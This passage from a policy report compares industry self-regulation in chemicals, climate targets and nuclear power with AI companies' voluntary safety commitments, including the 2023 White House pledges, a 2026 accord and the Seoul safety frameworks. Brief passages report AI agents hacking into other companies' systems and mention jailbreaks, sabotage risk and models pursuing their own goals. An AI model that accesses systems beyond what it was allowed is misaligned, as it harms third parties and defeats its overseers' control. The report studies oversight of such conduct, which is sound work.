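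The unadjusted figures in the early version make Responsible Care look successful. During the 1990s, toxic air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants, compared with 2.6% at other plants. But members were larger and had started out dirtier, and King and Lenox had found that large companies and heavy polluters tended to improve faster anyway. The case against Responsible Care therefore depends on statistical adjustments, although two teams reached similar conclusions using different ones.

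The programme seems to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that members' safety performance improved. This may be because companies have less reason to free ride on accident prevention. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, so advice on preventing one is worth following even if no competitor does the same, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

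### What outside certification added

Critics of Responsible Care often blamed the lack of outside checks. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes draw on outside coercion and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. By 2002, the chemical industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, members had to obtain certification from an outside auditor.

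Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, followed 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared how accidents changed at the plants of Responsible Care members and non-members after certification became compulsory for members. The average effect was not statistically significant. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement, and Responsible Care may already have prevented the accidents that were easiest to avoid. Auditors may also have been checking the wrong thing, because a company can have a system for managing risk that does not reduce it.

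### Climate targets that expired in 2020

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law made factories report their emissions. Most corporate climate targets are not backed by even that kind of reporting requirement, and a company that expects to miss its target can stop mentioning it. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (*Nature Climate Change*, 2025), Jiang, Kim and Lu examined 1,041 companies that had promised to cut emissions by 2020. They took the targets from CDP, an organisation that collects companies' environmental disclosures. Each target had to run for more than three years and cover at least 80% of either the company's direct emissions or the emissions from the energy it bought.

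Of the 1,041 companies, 633 (61%) met their targets and 88 (9%) reported missing them. The other 320 (31%) stopped reporting on their targets before the final results were due, though they still reported to CDP on other matters. Among only the companies that reported a result, the success rate was 88%.

Some of the 320 had replaced their targets with more ambitious ones. Finnair's 2020 target, for example, did not appear in its financial statements that year, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had instead promised to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045. But many of the companies seem to have been hiding failure. Jiang and colleagues used disclosed emissions to calculate results for the missing targets where they could, and found that 63% of those would have failed. If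 the same was true of all 320, about 290 companies in total missed their targets, more than three times the number that said so. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% happened in 2020.

The media covered only three of the 88 reported failures, and only 26 of the 88 companies acknowledged the failure in their sustainability reports. Jiang and colleagues found no significant effect of these failures on share prices, the tone of media coverage, environmental ratings or the number of shareholder proposals. By contrast, the companies' media coverage and environmental ratings had improved when they first announced their targets.

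The three companies whose failures made the news, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, had all admitted those failures in their own reports. FedEx and Kraft Heinz then received shareholder proposals on the environment, and their share prices fell by about 4% and 6% relative to what market movements would predict. Two companies are too few to show that the coverage caused the falls. But reporters who rely on such admissions will report honest companies' failures but miss targets that other companies quietly drop.

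In countries with mandatory environmental reporting, a smaller share of companies met their targets, mainly because more of the targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it. The reporting rules might have worked better if they had required a final report on every target a company had announced. The study's figures come largely from the companies themselves, though those that said they had succeeded did cut emissions more than those that admitted failure.

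### How nuclear utilities policed each other

US nuclear utilities went much further than the chemical companies or the companies with climate targets. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission called for strict government standards and told the industry to set and police its own. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies.

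In 2010, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. A team of about 20 studied the plant's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks at the plant. About a third of the team were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry. The inspectors watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined maintenance, training and management. INPO discouraged checklists because it did not want plants to aim merely to tick boxes.

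INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant serious operational problems and triggered a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At a dinner for the whole conference, INPO congratulated the plants with a 1.

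Bad grades also cost utilities money, because the industry's mutual insurer could see the ratings and charged better plants lower premiums. The insurer required utilities to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight. In practice, according to the oil spill commission, a utility that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could order a plant to close, and INPO told it about serious problems at particular plants.

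INPO used these powers against Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where its inspectors reported widespread safety problems from December 1984, including staff asleep on the job. INPO found the company's answers inadequate and kept sending inspectors and letters. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down, and an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for restarting it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Even with all its advantages, INPO needed more than three years to get this result.

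Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), explained why companies were willing to treat one of their own this way. After Three Mile Island, an accident at the worst-run plant could have threatened the future of every other plant, so the best operators had a strong interest in how the worst ones behaved. There were so few utilities that their chief executives knew one another. Regulation also limited competition between them, so a utility could lend engineers to a struggling plant without losing customers to it. The NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", added the threat of government intervention.

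Chemical executives also pressured laggards at industry meetings. But they relied largely on what each company reported about itself, whereas the nuclear executives had grades from inspectors who had been inside the plants.

INPO's effect on nuclear safety is hard to measure. Automatic emergency shutdowns became much less frequent in the decades after its founding, but the NRC was also tightening its oversight. Since every utility belonged to INPO, researchers cannot compare members with non-members as they did for Responsible Care. The system could also miss serious problems. In 2002 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio came close to disaster because of damage to the lid of its reactor vessel, and reviewers concluded that the plant and the NRC could have prevented it by following established procedures.

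The public could not judge the system because INPO kept the grades secret. In 1985 a review commissioned by the utilities, the Sillin Report, recommended publishing the names of the plants with excellent performance and of those needing special attention. This was the report's only recommendation that the industry did not accept. INPO also fought a nine-year legal battle with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader to keep its reports private. It argued that plant staff would speak less freely if their words might become public. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed confidentiality among the reasons INPO's system of accountability worked.

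This argument has some merit, as the attention paid to FedEx and Kraft Heinz suggests, but it is a better reason to keep interviews and inspectors' notes private than to hide the grades. People living near a plant cannot find out whether it has a 1 or a 4, or whether INPO grades leniently. Leniency is a reasonable worry because the industry funds INPO and its board consists mainly of chief executives. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised INPO for this conflict of interest and for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough.

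### What AI companies share with nuclear utilities

AI developers have also made joint safety pledges, including to the White House in 2023. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models resemble nuclear utilities in some ways but lack several of the conditions that gave INPO its power.

| Condition | US nuclear utilities | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 26 in 2010 | A handful |
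| Shared reputation | An accident at one plant could threaten all of them | An accident at one company could bring restrictions on all of them |
| Expertise | Largely inside the industry | Largely inside the industry |
| Competition | Limited by regulation | Direct, for customers, staff and investment |
| Technology | A few known designs at fixed sites | New models several times a year |
| Permission to operate | A federal licence | No federal licence needed to release a model |
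| Insurance | A mutual insurer that sees safety ratings | No shared insurer with access to safety ratings |

Competition is probably the hardest difference to overcome. A developer that helped a rival fix its safety testing might also help it release a model sooner, and inspectors on loan from one company would see another's unreleased work. Oil companies raised similar concerns about trade secrets and antitrust law when the oil spill commission proposed a safety institute for them. Permanent inspectors with no ties to a competitor would reduce the problem, but an AI institute would have to match industry pay to recruit them. INPO matched industry pay, and its 2010 budget was $99 million.

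An INPO grade could remain useful for two years because the reactor changed little in that time, but an AI developer might replace its main model several times between inspections. Inspectors would therefore need to judge how the company tests and releases models in general, which would reintroduce the weakness of certifying a management system without checking its results.

Other conditions are easier to create. Congress could require licences or insurance. Even the nuclear utilities' cooperation was new, and it took the meltdown at Three Mile Island to bring it about. Before then, according to Rees, each had behaved like an "island unto itself".

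The oil industry's experience also suggests that a lobby group should not run such a body. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards while lobbying against regulation, and industry officials told the oil spill commission that those standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". The commission concluded that a safety institute had to be separate from the lobby group, and this advice applies equally to the proposed AI standards body.

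An industry body cannot replace the regulator either. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". By then, banks such as Bear Stearns had failed to assess how a sharp fall in house prices would affect their mortgage investments.

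## The White House agreements with AI companies of 2023 and 2026

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary safety commitments to the administration of President Joe Biden. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). In September 2026 six companies signed a shorter agreement with President Donald Trump. Neither agreement is legally binding. The 2023 commitments ranged from weapons risks to training for students, and nobody was assigned to check what the companies did about them. The 2026 agreement deals mostly with how companies should supervise themselves, and a government task force follows up on it.

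### The eight commitments of 2023

The Biden administration grouped the commitments under safety, security and public trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company from 0% to 100% on each commitment, based on public evidence that the company had kept it by the end of 2024.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
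|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts attack the models to look for dangerous abilities and other risks | 35% |
| Information sharing | Exchange information about risks with governments and each other | 53% |
| Model-weight security | Protect the files that make up a trained model | 17% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses | 34% |
| Content provenance | Mark AI-made sound and images so that people can recognise them | 92% |
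| Public reporting | Publish what each model can do, its limits and its safety tests | 64% |
| Societal risk research | Study harms such as bias, and protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help people understand AI | 35% |

The 17% average for model weights comes from the study's abstract, which also reports that 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. In the study's detailed scores, however, the software company Palantir received full marks, which would raise the average to 23% and leave 10 companies with zero.

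The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than any already released, including OpenAI's GPT-4. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best, so the commitments also applied to new models from companies behind the leaders. The signatories said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

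### Thirty yes-or-no questions

The White House never defined what would count as keeping a promise, so Wang and colleagues took 30 phrases word for word from the commitments and wrote a test for each. Two researchers separately searched the 16 companies' own publications, such as blog posts, research papers and model documentation. For each phrase, they gave each company a 1 or a 0, with a source and a quotation to justify the score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so many of the phrases must have been hard to interpret.

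The average score across all 30 indicators was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments better suited the first group's existing practices.

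The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because the researchers accepted membership of the Forum as evidence for two of the indicators on information sharing. But those two indicators can explain less than 7 percentage points of it.

The 92% for content provenance is the most misleading figure. Half the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and the researchers automatically gave each of them the full four points. Leaving out those 32 points would lower the overall average to about 50%.

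To score the commitment on third-party reporting, for example, Wang and colleagues split it into two indicators. A company met the first if it had set up a bounty, contest or prize for people who report weaknesses in its AI systems, and the second if it had added AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Adobe had extended its existing programme to Firefly, its image generator, but had not started a new one, so it got one point out of two.

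| Companies | New bounty, contest or prize | AI added to existing programme | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Inflection | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| The other eight | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Adobe's score looks harsh because either arrangement gives an outsider a reason to report a flaw. If the researchers had given full marks for either one, the average for this commitment would have been 50% instead of 34%.

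In another way, the scoring was lenient, because a programme could earn points while excluding important problems. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. The Google, Microsoft and Meta bounties excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Some companies may have widened their programmes before Wang and colleagues scored them. But Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that the commitment was vague enough for a bounty with large exclusions to comply.

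### What a zero and a one mean

A score of 0 means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment, but it doesn't prove that the company broke it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish what they were doing. They may also have good reason not to reveal how they guard their model weights, because the details could help a thief. Still, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each published enough to earn two of the three points on weight security, so other companies could probably have disclosed more without much risk.

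A score of 1 means that a company published evidence of conduct that fitted the phrase. It doesn't show that the pledge caused the conduct. All 16 companies got a point for describing what their models can do, but a company trying to sell a model would do that anyway. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

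The researchers excluded leaks and media reports, which is fair to the companies but leaves out some of the best evidence of how well they kept their promises. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, yet Transformer cites a 2024 Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower told the Post that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. The scores therefore measure adoption, in Proctor's sense, better than they measure fidelity.

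To tell whether the pledges changed anything, researchers would need data on what the companies did before signing, or on what similar companies did without signing. King and Lenox had both kinds of data for Responsible Care, but neither existed for AI companies. The 53% is best read as a measure of how much the companies had made public, and the true rate of compliance could be higher or lower.

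### Three recommendations for future agreements

Wang and colleagues drew three lessons for governments that negotiate such commitments. The first is to be precise and state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. In 2023 companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. The researchers had to define "empower" themselves, and took it to mean having an identifiable team with enough resources or authority to address risks. They found public evidence of such a team only at Google and Inflection.

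They also recommended fitting commitments to each company's business. The 16 signatories made almost identical promises, although some mostly did not develop models and so had few weights to protect. A zero for weight protection at such a company lowers the average score but does not indicate a danger.

The third recommendation is to let the public check whether companies keep their commitments. For example, six months after signing, companies could publish a report listing what they did about each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic for a web page that matches its actions to each of its voluntary commitments, including those from the 2024 summit in Seoul. The page is a self-report, but it gives outsiders specific claims to check.

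### The accord of September 2026

By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked into other companies. In a poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The administration still preferred to work with the companies instead of regulating them, according to the vice president's remarks in Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

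On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. All except xAI had also signed in 2023. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but are not among the six.

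The one-page accord has four steps. Each company promised "robust internal controls" on its AI, including work to stop its systems from hacking or accessing other systems in unintended ways. It also promised an independent external auditor, monitoring by its own staff, and a board committee to evaluate what the internal and external auditors report. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) noted that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised it before.

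The internal team, for example, closely resembles the 2023 promise to empower trust and safety teams. Of the five returning companies, only Google had public evidence of keeping that promise. Having a team is also not enough if managers ignore it. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

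The auditor's job is also open to interpretation. It is to assess whether a company's controls work, according to Rugaber and colleagues at the Associated Press, or whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. An auditor could do much of the first job by examining procedures, but the second requires testing the models.

The accord originally contained no dates. Trump called it "morally binding", and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty under its terms.

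### The task force and its deadlines

Trump said at the signing that he might create a board of about ten people to watch over the companies. On October 4 he announced the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and the technology investor David Sacks, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, is one of the vice chairs. The force adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026).

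On December 3 the force's leaders met the six companies and agreed on deadlines, which the White House published that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
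| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

None of these dates had passed when Stan's article appeared on December 6. The pledges remained voluntary.

The task force and the companies made progress by agreeing on deadlines for four previously undated steps, which took them about nine weeks. Biden's officials had said they would keep reminding companies of their responsibilities, but they created no way to monitor what the companies did. Trump's task force can make the repeated approaches that Bowen recommended, and it has already made one.

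However, most of the deadlines are for preparatory steps. A company can hire an auditor by December 31 and never receive a completed audit, because nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish. A roadmap is only a plan, and the NTSB would keep a recommendation open at that stage. The companies have promised only to "aim" for a board review in January, so a company that tries and fails to hold one has still kept its promise.

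The order of the deadlines could also cause problems. Companies must choose their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors will presumably check. An auditor chosen this early may help improve a weak draft, but may then be reluctant to criticise standards it helped write. Because each company decides how demanding its internal standards are, a company with low standards could pass its audit while one with high standards fails.

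The task force must also complete a report within 120 days of its creation, or around February 1, 2027. The report must cover the risks and opportunities of AI and what the federal government should be responsible for. It would be a good place to list which companies had met their deadlines, but that isn't part of its stated purpose.

### How the accord compares with the recommendations

The 2026 accord, with its December deadlines, follows some of Wang and colleagues' advice.

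| Recommendation | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord and deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Be precise | Broad aims, with no dates and no test of success | Dated steps, some easy to check, but each company sets its own standards |
| Fit the company | Almost identical promises from 16 very different companies | Identical promises from six companies that have more in common |
| Let the public check | Companies agreed to report on their models, but not on most of the commitments | Auditors' reports go to a board committee, and only the roadmap has to be announced |

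The clearest gain is in precision. It is much easier to check whether a company has hired an auditor than whether it has "advanced privacy". But some of this gain comes from promising less. In 2023 the companies named particular dangers to test for, including biological and chemical weapons and models that copy themselves. The accord's four steps concern supervision, and each company largely decides what its controls should prevent.

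The promises fit the companies better in 2026 than in 2023, mainly because fewer companies signed. Nvidia, chiefly a chipmaker, still has the same deadlines as OpenAI. But an auditor and a board committee suit almost any large company, so uniform promises do less harm now than they did for model weights in 2023.

The public's ability to check the companies' commitments has improved least. None of the five dated promises requires a company to publish its standards, its auditor's findings or the board's conclusions. In January, the public may learn that all six companies have auditors without learning what those auditors find. INPO's grades were also secret, but the nuclear utilities' insurer used them to set premiums. The accord does not provide for any outside body to use AI audits in a similar way.

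### The argument over self-policing

Supporters of voluntary agreements value their speed and flexibility. Legislation takes time, and AI developers release new models several times a year. Several people told Transformer that the 2023 commitments were a good first step because they let policymakers see possible policies in action before writing laws. Wang and colleagues add that companies free from legal risk can try different ways of meeting a commitment and use the same methods in several countries. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord was meant to balance regulation with room for innovation, including in safety.

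Critics doubt that companies will police themselves when doing so is expensive. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, told the Associated Press that the only way to reduce the risks was through legal liability, regulation and a change in the developers' race, whose harms fall on the public. Responsible Care partly supports this argument, since it seems to have reduced accidents but not routine pollution. An AI agent that hacks another company falls between the two, because the victim bears the direct damage but the developer's reputation also suffers.

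Even supporters of private auditing see gaps in the accord. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly to stop careless firms from undercutting those that do the work properly. The auditor's industry would gain from such rules, but the worry is reasonable because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a cheap or lenient one.

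Shortly before the accord, Gadinis (2026) argued in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that AI companies already have internal safety systems but lack independent standard-setting and auditing. He proposed these instead of a regulator under White House control. An independent body could supply the common standards that the accord leaves out, but it would still need a way to make companies follow them.

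The two sides also disagree about what should come next. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the accord only "a start". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, thanks to Trump's leadership. Events since 2023 give some reason to doubt that a voluntary agreement will lead to federal law. The first signatories promised to keep their commitments until regulation replaced them, and three years later the White House responded to a series of hacking incidents with another voluntary agreement.

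## The Seoul commitments and the rewriting of company safety frameworks

In May 2024, ten months after the first White House commitments, 16 AI companies made a more demanding promise to the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish safety frameworks that set limits on the risks they would accept, and to stop work on any model they could not keep within those limits. Four more companies joined later. Most of the 20 published a framework, but several of the best-known companies have since rewritten the parts that would have required them to stop work on a model.

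### What the companies promised

The full text appears in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company had to publish its framework by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. The framework had to name thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless adequately reduced, explain how the company chose them, and give examples. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

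The promise to publish safety frameworks had a deadline, so anyone could check in February 2025 whether companies had kept it. Because the promise to stop applies only once a model becomes dangerous enough, outsiders can't tell before then which companies intend to keep it.

The agreement also allows for change: the companies' approaches to the commitments "may evolve in the future", provided that the companies explain the changes publicly. This clause covers all eight numbered paragraphs of the agreement, including the fourth, which contains the promise not to develop or deploy. On a literal reading, a company can withdraw that promise and still honour the Seoul agreement, as long as it publishes its reasons.

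The agreement did not make anyone responsible for checking whether companies kept their commitments, and in practice non-profit groups did the tracking. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the agreement in the UK government's press release announcing it, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but added that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it.

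### Who published a framework

METR, one of those groups, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what each signatory has published. By December 2025, the position was as follows.

| | Original 16 signatories | Four later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
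| Published something else | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on devices) | None |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

The ten original signatories in the top row had all published some version of a framework by the Paris summit, several of them only days before. xAI's was a draft, which the company did not finish until August 2025. Most of the companies that missed the deadline never caught up. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that there were still 12 frameworks in March 2026. That July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had no published framework, and urged Mistral to publish a full one.

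Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group run by Tyler Johnston, published a harsher count in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. It found that only six of the 16 original companies had publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Meta and xAI were among the other ten, although both had published documents. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B−. METR's list records whether a framework exists, while The Midas Project also judged what was in it. The two Canadian counts similarly differed in what they included.

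A company can publish a framework that leaves out most of what it promised in Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) examined the frameworks published by 12 of the 20 signatories. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting its development. Only Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI included all three, so just six of the 20 signatories had published a framework with the main features they had promised.

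METR recorded only whether each framework contained each element. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Much of the problem was wording such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" at the points where a company would have to act. A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised more than they did, even if the standards of nuclear power are too demanding for a field this young.

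### Whether companies follow what they publish

*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post written when the Seoul agreement came out, complained that people paid almost no attention to whether companies were following their safety policies. Compliance is hard to judge partly because the wording often leaves room for argument, as in a dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available to the public in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its model card, the usual report on a model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was meeting them.

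The signatories had promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to be open about how they carried out the commitments, but set no deadline for publishing the results. If Google finished its tests before March, publishing the model card late did not break any explicit commitment. The parliamentarians' criticism still had merit, because for three weeks the public could not tell whether Google had done the tests.

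Companies sometimes report their own lapses. Anthropic was the first to publish a framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In an October 2024 entry in its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) reviewed the policy's first year and listed several requirements it had not fully met. It had finished one round of tests three days later than its three-month interval allowed. In some tests it had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as taking the best of several attempts, so the results could have understated those abilities.

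Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had posed more than minimal risk. This is the company's own assessment, though a company hiding something serious would probably not disclose that it was three days late. Anthropic then extended the rule's interval from three months to six because the shorter one had led to rushed tests. That reason is plausible, but the new rule is also easier to keep.

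### Promises changed before they applied

A company that changes a rule just before it would apply leaves no breach on record, unlike one that changes a rule after breaking it. In May 2025 Anthropic was about to introduce its "ASL-3" safeguards, which protect its more capable models against theft and against misuse for making weapons. On May 14 it amended a footnote on theft. The security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered. The amended version excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone compromised by a state, so Anthropic no longer had to show that the safeguards would stop a skilled employee from stealing a model. Anthropic called the revision minor, and eight days after making it announced that the safeguards were in force.

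Anthropic made a larger change to its safety policy in February 2026. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks of the model pursuing its own goals to an acceptable level. On February 10 it said its latest model had not crossed this threshold, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, in a new version of the policy, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement for a written case.

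Anthropic still faces some scrutiny under the new policy. It had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, and it now publishes reports on the risks of all its public models every three to six months. But Anthropic can now report that a risk is high, whereas the old policy required it to show that the risk was acceptable.

The same February revision, version 3.0, also removed the old policy's central promise. Anthropic had described version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) changed the stronger protections for future models into recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

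Other companies have changed their frameworks too. The table compares earlier and later versions.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | *May 2025:* will not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it can keep the risks acceptable | *February 2026:* will keep its existing safeguards, but promises stronger ones only under certain conditions, which depend on its rivals |
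| OpenAI | *December 2023:* will not deploy a model whose risk is still rated above "medium" after safeguards | *April 2025:* will not deploy a highly capable model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, but may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | *February 2025:* the written case for a model's safety "will be updated" | *September 2025:* the case "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
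| xAI | *February 2025:* outside experts will test its safeguards | *August 2025:* "may" give outside experts unredacted versions of its publications |

OpenAI attached conditions to its new clause. Before adjusting its requirements, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions limit what OpenAI can do, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

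Stelling and colleagues found several other changes in Google DeepMind's framework. The earlier version defined one threshold as AI that speeds up AI research to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate, while the later one refers only to "historical rates". Google also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and allowed itself to justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models. The new version also covered new dangers, including AI that manipulates people, so it wasn't weaker throughout.

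Meta's framework had exceptions from the start. In 2025 Meta promised to "stop development" of any model that reached the framework's critical threshold and that it could not make safe. But a model reached that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a rival's model already offered the same help, Meta's model would not reach the threshold, however dangerous it was. Meta also promised to protect a model that reached the threshold from theft only as far as was "commercially practicable".

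Clauses that let companies loosen their safety commitments because of competitors spread quickly. Anthropic's first policy had allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival heading for imminent catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Within a year, Google, Meta and OpenAI had frameworks in which a competitor's conduct could lower their own obligations. Stelling and colleagues warn that this ties the companies together, because a company that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for the others.

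The Seoul agreement lets companies revise their frameworks but requires them to give reasons. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the weaker wording at Google DeepMind and xAI. If they are right, those two companies fell short of what they had agreed in Seoul, even if every change was sensible. Anthropic gave up the most important promise, but it followed the procedure for doing so more closely than the others. It published its reasons at length and keeps all the old versions of its framework online, so anyone can compare them.

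### Whether stopping alone would reduce risk

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do. If it paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could end up less safe than if Anthropic had kept going. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

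A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and each of four rivals has a 2% chance, all independent of each other. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then

$$1 - 0.99 \times 0.98^4 \approx 8.7\%.$$

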